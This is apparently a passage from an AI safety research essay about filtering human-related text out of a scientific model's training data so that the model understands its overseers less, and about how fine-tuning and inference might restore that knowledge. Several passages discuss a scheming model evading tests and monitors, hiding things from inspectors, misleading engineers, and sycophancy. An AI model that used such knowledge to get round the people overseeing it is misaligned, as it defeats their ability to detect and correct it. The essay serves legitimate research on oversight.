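Rathi and Radford also ran their fine-tuning test on RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject. For their largest models, undoing RMU took two thirds as much medical text as undoing document filtering and a thirteenth as much as undoing token removal. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, but the decline was steeper for RMU.

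For a STEM AI, resistance to fine-tuning matters most if developers later train it on text about people, for example to make it follow instructions. This resistance doesn't justify low recall in the filter, because a model pretrained on text about people already has the knowledge.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering does not protect against information that a model receives while in use. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of the expert-selected papers. The models received only the questions in the "closed-book" version. The "open-book" version also included the abstract containing each answer.

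The filtered models did well on the open-book version. They had learned to read scientific prose from the rest of the corpus, and they didn't need knowledge of the subject to find an answer in the text they were given. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at this. However, no combination of methods worked when the developers fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstracts.

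Each abstract in the open-book questions was meant to make the answer obvious to a non-expert. The results therefore show that a filtered model can find a fact in a text, but not that it can use a body of knowledge to plan something. Still, a STEM AI with a search tool could look up what the filter had removed, and engineers who explained their objections to a design would be telling it something about themselves. Developers would need to control what the AI reads during use as well as during training.

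### Models trained on biological sequences

The developers of some biological models have filtered sequences in a similar way. ESM3 (2024) models proteins, while Evo (2024) and Evo 2 (2025) model DNA. They learn patterns in biological sequences much as language models learn patterns in text. For the open version of ESM3, the developers removed viral sequences and others associated with an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. The Evo developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

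These exclusions are simpler than filtering text because a sequence database usually records which organism a sequence came from, so developers can find nearly all the viral entries without a classifier. If missed data were the only problem, the models should have learned little about the excluded viruses.

Later tests suggest otherwise. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training Evo 2 on the kind of viral data its developers had excluded partly restored its ability to make predictions about such viruses, including one absent from the new training data. The recovery was limited. The model reached 0.6 on one measure, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

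Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a collaboration between Scale AI, two universities and two safety organisations. The collaborators found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of a model such as Evo 2 even after its developers filter the training data, and that common techniques can recover it. One plausible explanation is that the excluded viruses follow some of the same biological rules as the genomes that stayed in, so the model could learn those rules without training on the excluded sequences.

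If that is right, even a filter with perfect recall would not guarantee that a model stays ignorant of a subject, because the model may be able to infer part of it from related examples that the filter was right to keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for language models too. The open questions are whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved, how much data that would take and how the answer changes with scale.

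### Larger models

All the language models in these experiments are small by current standards, and a larger model might learn more from the same missed text. The evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, which they take as a sign that filtering works better on larger models.

That is a comparison with an unfiltered model of the same size, so it doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose the loss on medical text falls in proportion to C^−α for unfiltered models and C^−β for filtered ones, where C is the training compute and β is smaller than α. Leaving constants aside, an unfiltered model needs only C^(β/α) to match a filtered model trained with C, so:

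slowdown = C / C^(β/α) = C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. The filtered model's loss on medical text still falls as compute grows, but more slowly than the unfiltered model's. For a STEM AI, the absolute loss matters more than the slowdown, because overseers care whether the system can predict them, not how much better another system would be at it.

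Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are close to that size, but they all have the same number of parameters and learned relatively little. Llama 3.1 8B is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text. It scored 64.6 percent on the multiple-choice version and 46.3 percent on the cloze version, compared with 43.2 and 36.3 percent for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. A model that learns so much more from ordinary text might also learn more from missed text.

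Newer work hasn't closed the gap for language models. *DETER* tests models only up to about 1 billion parameters and says its trends may not extend to larger models or other subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered protein models of the same size after further training, so the effect of the filter can be separated from the effect of scale. A similar study of missed text would train language models of several sizes on corpora with, say, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of the target text filtered out.

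## Whether those results carry over to knowledge about people

Most text never mentions hazardous biology, but mentions of people are hard to avoid, even in physics papers. No training run has shown how much this difference matters, so any case for or against transfer depends on arguments and on experiments with other subjects.

### Reasons to expect similar results

Much of the research on people is in fields that already have labels, such as psychology and sociology, and its specialised findings are precise facts. One example is how much more often people agree to a large request after granting a small one, which is as specific as the list of animals a virus can infect. A model can't easily infer either fact, so a filter that removes nearly every paper reporting it should keep the model from learning it.

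Developers of a STEM AI can also accept losing more harmless data than chatbot developers can, because a STEM AI doesn't need the history and law that users expect a chatbot to know. They could set a very low threshold for removing papers and lose half of the harmless ones, as long as enough physics and chemistry remained to train on.

Rathi and Radford suspect that their results extend beyond medicine, but they did not test this. One example they give is text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, which a scheming model could use to avoid detection. Such text is a much narrower target for filtering than everything about people, and it includes some of what Kumar and Garrabrant most wanted to keep from a system.

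### What language and scientific argument carry

Human-related content is far more common than hazardous biology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed just under 1 percent of pretraining documents with its threshold at 0.5, whereas a collection like peS2o might be 30 percent human-related. At the same recall, a filter for human-related content would leave about thirty times as much target text in a corpus of the same size. Recall would probably be lower too, because writing about people has no closed vocabulary like virology's.

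Ordinary language also carries some knowledge of people. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 openly available models a standard psychological test. In each story, a character puts an object such as a book in one place, and someone else moves it while the character is either watching or away. The model then completes a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks" than after "looks". This effect was no larger in people than in many of the models, so the statistics of language could in principle account for it. The main result was that people's answers depended much more than any model's on whether the character had seen the move, which the statistics of language could not explain.

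Scientific prose often uses "thinks" and related verbs. A chemistry textbook may attribute a belief to people by explaining that chemists once believed burning wood released a substance called phlogiston, and then show that the belief was false. Replies to expected objections, which a document filter has to leave in, do something similar when they supply information a doubtful reader lacks.

Models may even learn whom to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training text confirmed than from sources it contradicted. Models could learn the same thing from a scientific corpus, which contains many failed replications and corrected results.

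### 750 million tokens in the missed papers

In the example of 10 million papers, 30 percent of them human-related, a filter with 95 percent recall missed 150,000 human-related papers. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, these contain 750 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens of biology papers to attack its filtered models, so the filtered scientific corpus would contain two and a half times as much text from human-related papers as that attack used. If developers repeated every paper six times during training, the model would process 4.5 billion tokens from the missed papers.

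The comparison is useful as a warning, but it leaves out several things:

- If only a fifth of the missed papers were full texts and the rest abstracts, as in peS2o, they would contain about 180 million tokens.
- Most of a missed paper may have nothing to do with people. If all were like the fisheries paper, with two relevant paragraphs in sixty, 750 million tokens would include only 25 million about people.
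- The attackers' papers contained the answers to the test questions and came at the end of training, whereas missed papers would be scattered among tens of billions of other tokens.
- The attack didn't fully restore the missing knowledge, so 300 million tokens isn't a threshold above which a filter fails.

Other measures suggest that far less text can be enough. In *DETER*, a filtered model with about a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss after training on 100,000 tokens from PubMed, or about twenty papers at 5,000 tokens each. The difference is probably due partly to what the experiments measured. A model can quickly learn how medical papers are worded, which lowers its loss, without learning enough medicine to answer exam questions. Neither figure measures how much scattered text a STEM AI would need in order to learn to predict its overseers.

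### Precise knowledge and tendencies

*Deep Ignorance* discusses why its filter worked when filters for toxic text had disappointed. It describes two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which trained models on text without toxic or otherwise harmful content and then trained them to behave safely. Some attacks through the prompt worked better on these models than on models that had read the harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* also reports further tests on the Maini models. Filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning, and a prompt containing examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave badly.

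Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. *Deep Ignorance* conjectures that this applies only to tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests. A model needs no precise knowledge to insult someone. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, so a filter can remove it.

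The conjecture covers only part of what a model might understand about people. It predicts that filtering would work on the results of a conformity experiment, which are precise and appear in few papers. It makes no prediction about the everyday understanding that people have goals, can be mistaken and dislike being caught out. That understanding is a broad ability that a model can pick up from almost any text, so it is neither precise nor rare. It also isn't a tendency, because a model could understand how to mislead an engineer and have no inclination to do it.

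Rathi and Radford suggest that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions because medical words were unfamiliar, whereas toxic text is harder to recognise this way because its words also appear in harmless sentences. Most words about people also have harmless uses. A model trained on filtered physics will be familiar with "stress", "attention" and "agent", and may be able to partly interpret a sentence that uses them about a person.

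The toxicity studies are less discouraging for a STEM AI than they first appear, because they mainly tested whether filtering made models behave better, whereas a STEM AI's developers want it to make a model understand less. Rathi and Radford cite work showing that models with less toxic text in pretraining are worse at recognising toxicity. That is a drawback for a chatbot, which developers want to notice abusive requests, but a similar loss of understanding about people would be the purpose of the filter for a STEM AI. The studies don't show how large that loss would be.

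### Inference from the text that remains

A model may also infer what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements giving distances and directions between known cities and five cities identified only by code numbers. No single statement was enough to identify a city. When asked which city a code number stood for, the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time. They could also choose the typical food of the unnamed place, although the statements never mentioned food.

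In another task, the models were trained only on the results of single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but in 22 of 24 cases the probabilities they gave revealed which coin they had been trained on. They had combined many observations that were each almost useless alone. A scientific corpus contains similarly small pieces of information about people, such as a braking delay in one traffic paper and a daily peak in electricity demand in another.

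In these tasks, GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to connect a code number to it. By contrast, a model trained on a filtered corpus that never mentioned embarrassment would have no existing concept of it to draw on. The model might still learn the pattern without a name for it, such as that reported catches fall when patrols begin, and use it in its predictions.

*Connecting the Dots* describes the ability as unreliable and says models of the time were unlikely to show it where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and newer models have long overtaken both. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites later studies in which advanced models used this kind of reasoning to act in unsafe ways, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Those models were trained on a great deal of text about people, so the studies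 don't show that a filtered model could do the same.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much the rest of a corpus teaches about a withheld skill. In their main experiments, they trained models on chess games and excluded some or all replies to check from the training penalty. They then compared models that predicted the rest of the games equally well. For this skill, the odds of a legal reply followed a simple rule:

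odds = f × odds with full training + (1 − f) × odds with no training on the skill

Here f is the share of the skill's examples that remained in training, and the last term represents what the model learned from the rest of chess. Marosi and Antal estimate that at an early stage, the odds with no training on the skill were about 13 percent of the odds with full training. At a later stage, they were about 1.5 percent.

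Suppose the same rule held for questions about people, and a model trained on unfiltered text got 90 percent right, which is odds of 9 to 1. A filtered model would then get these shares right:

| Target text that the filter misses | Rest of the corpus teaches a lot (13%) | Rest of the corpus teaches little (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 56% | 18% |
| None | 54% | 12% |

Better recall makes a large difference in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column even a perfect filter achieves little more than one with 95 percent recall. Precise findings from psychology probably belong on the right and everyday understanding on the left. The rule is a rough guide at best, because Marosi and Antal had to adjust it for most of the other skills they tried.

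Some of their models were trained only on games without a check. When first given a position with a check, these models still ranked the move that was played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with full training. They were much worse at identifying which moves were legal. What the models learned also didn't always transfer. For example, training on replies to a knight's check, which a player can't block, did not help with checks where blocking was the only legal reply. Chess is also a favourable case for inference because the same few rules govern every position, whereas how close strangers stand to each other doesn't follow from physics.

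The filtered chess models also recovered quickly. When Marosi and Antal put all the replies back, the most advanced models needed less than 1 percent of the training text a new model would need, or between 3 and 7.5 percent counting a short warm-up without the replies. They conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that models need less training to regain it as they improve. So a STEM AI that later received even a modest amount of text about people might catch up fast.

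### Very capable models

A sufficiently capable model might not need scattered hints, because it could in principle work out psychology as people once did. It could also work out much about its situation without any psychology. A filter for human-related content would keep evolutionary biology research that explains why animals hide from predators and bluff their rivals. The model could easily infer from that research that a system under inspection can gain by hiding something.

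One reply is that people discovered psychology by observing people. By reasoning alone, a system could infer that an inspector has limited attention, but not which warning light a tired engineer will overlook. A filter might therefore leave the general idea of deception in place but remove the details that make deception succeed. That protection would weaken once the system had spent months reading engineers' comments on its work.

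Rathi and Radford also reply that a model lacking knowledge has to reason at length to replace it, and developers can monitor that written reasoning. A perfect monitor would make the filter unnecessary, but an imperfect one is more likely to catch the model's reasoning when the model has to write more of it. This reply works for long derivations but not for what a model infers during training, because the models in *Connecting the Dots* answered without any written reasoning.

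A filter that only delays a model's understanding of people could still be useful. Kumar and Garrabrant were especially worried about bugs in the first powerful system, and the delay might last while its builders are still finding them. It is not known how long a filter would delay everyday social understanding.

### The cost to medicine, neuroscience and epidemiology

A strict filter would do little harm to protein folding or materials science, but the sciences that study people's bodies would lose much more. The table applies two filters from earlier examples. The moderate one has 95 percent recall and removes 5 percent of harmless papers, and the aggressive one has 99.5 percent recall and removes 60 percent of them. The first column is a guess at how much of each field reports or assumes something about behaviour, thought or feeling.

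| Field | Human-related papers | Removed by the moderate filter | Removed by the aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 40% | 41% | 76% |
| Neuroscience | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Epidemiology | 80% | 77% | 92% |

In the Common Pile's version of peS2o, that would mean the moderate filter removes about 1 million of the 2.4 million medical papers and the aggressive one removes 1.8 million. The real losses would probably be higher, because harmless papers in these fields resemble human-related ones, so a classifier would remove more of them by mistake.

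Medicine would keep most of its chemistry, pathology and genetics. It would lose many clinical trials, because researchers record pain, mood and whether patients took their tablets. The model might also misinterpret the trials that remained. Researchers give some patients a dummy pill because expecting to get better can itself make people feel better. A model without that knowledge could learn that trials have control groups but would have trouble designing a good one.

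In neuroscience, filtering would leave material on nerve cells, ion channels and most animal experiments, but remove nearly everything that links the human brain to thought. The damage would be greatest in epidemiology, where the model could learn how a virus enters a cell and how fast it mutates, but not how an epidemic slows when frightened people stay at home. It might design a vaccine but badly misjudge how many people would accept it.

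Hiding tokens would preserve more of these papers than removing them entirely. Rathi and Radford removed medicine with only a small loss in biology, but biology has a large literature of its own. *Deep Ignorance* limited the damage in another way, by replacing removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. Developers of a STEM AI could likewise add more animal physiology or laboratory virology, but nothing similar could replace the research on how epidemics depend on behaviour.

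### The missing experiment

The most direct test would train otherwise identical models on four versions of a scientific corpus:

1. the full corpus
2. the corpus without human-related documents
3. the corpus with human-related tokens hidden
4. the corpus without a random selection of documents, equal in size to those missing from the second version

The fourth version shows how much of any loss comes from having less text. All four should exclude general web pages, since the models could learn more about people from a few million of these than from the papers. Developers should also train several models on each version, because differences between single runs can be due to chance.

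Each test of knowledge about people needs a control that is as similar as possible in form:

| Test | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology questions | What did volunteers do after a confident partner gave a wrong answer? | Physics and chemistry questions of similar difficulty |
| Social reasoning | What will an engineer do after a colleague ignores her warning? | What will a pump do after a valve fails? |
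| Belief attribution | Where will John look for a book that someone moved while he was out? | Where does a photograph show a book that someone moved after it was taken? |
| Retraining | How much text does the model need to learn real findings from psychology? | How much does it need to learn the same findings with the outcomes shuffled? |

The photograph and John's belief are both out of date, but only the belief involves a mind. A filtered model that failed both questions might be bad at following stories. A model that passed the photograph question but failed the one about John would probably lack an understanding of belief.

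The retraining test adapts a control used by Marosi and Antal. They retrained their chess models either on real replies to check or on replies with the move labels scrambled by a fixed rule. A new model needed about the same amount of text to learn either set. The filtered models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much text to learn the scrambled replies as the real ones, so they must already have learned something about the real ones. If a filtered STEM AI learned real psychology much faster than shuffled psychology, it would have knowledge that ordinary questions might not reveal.

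If the conjecture in *Deep Ignorance* extends to people as suggested above, filtering should lower scores on psychology questions much more than scores on social reasoning and belief attribution. Physics and chemistry scores should stay about the same for models trained on the second and fourth versions of the corpus.

### Tests that a small model can pass

The experiment can show a loss of understanding only if the unfiltered model has some understanding to begin with. The 41 models Trott and colleagues tested averaged 56.4 percent accuracy on the belief test, where guessing would give 50. The best model scored 74.5 percent, and people scored 82.7. Only 14 of the models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

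*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed the Olmo2 and Pythia models through pretraining and reports that improvement on the belief test depended on both model size and the number of training tokens. The best Olmo2 model has 13 billion parameters. Pythia models were trained on about a tenth as much text as Olmo2 models of similar size, and the *Deep Ignorance* models have the same architecture as one of the Pythia models.

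Fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt also seem to significantly affect scores, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Examples about people would give a filtered model some of the information the filter removed, so the examples should come from the photograph version of the test.

The test also needs stories in which the character saw the move, because a model that always chose the first location would get every false-belief story right without understanding any of them. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do better when the character's belief is false but worse when it is true. Trott and colleagues include both kinds of story, but their 192 passages are 16 versions each of 12 scenarios. Developers would need roughly 400 independent passages to detect a fall in accuracy from 60 to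 50 percent with reasonable reliability.

Psychology questions are more promising for models of moderate size. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 44.9 percent on MMLU, about 20 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so there is room to measure a decline. Such tests are of little use below 2 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found their smaller models too weak to show whether filtering affected performance on medical questions, and even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly until Rathi and Radford trained them on web pages selected for educational value.

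A scientific corpus may be too small to train a much larger model well. The Common Pile's three main scientific sources contain about 10.7 million full papers, or 54 billion tokens at 5,000 per paper, ignoring duplicates. If the filter kept 68 percent, as in the example with 30 percent human-related papers, 36 billion tokens would remain. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites work showing that repeating data starts to help less after about four passes, which here would come to roughly 146 billion tokens. That is enough for a model with about 7 billion parameters, by the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model could probably answer some psychology questions but might fail the belief test even without a filter, especially since scientific papers contain few stories.

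Developers should therefore train the unfiltered model first and drop any test on which it does no better than guessing. For smaller models, they could measure loss on passages about people in traffic, fisheries and epidemic papers, and compare it with loss on other passages from the same papers. This would at least show whether filtering hurt the model's predictions more on passages about people than on the others, and it would work for models too small to do better than guessing on any question-and-answer test.
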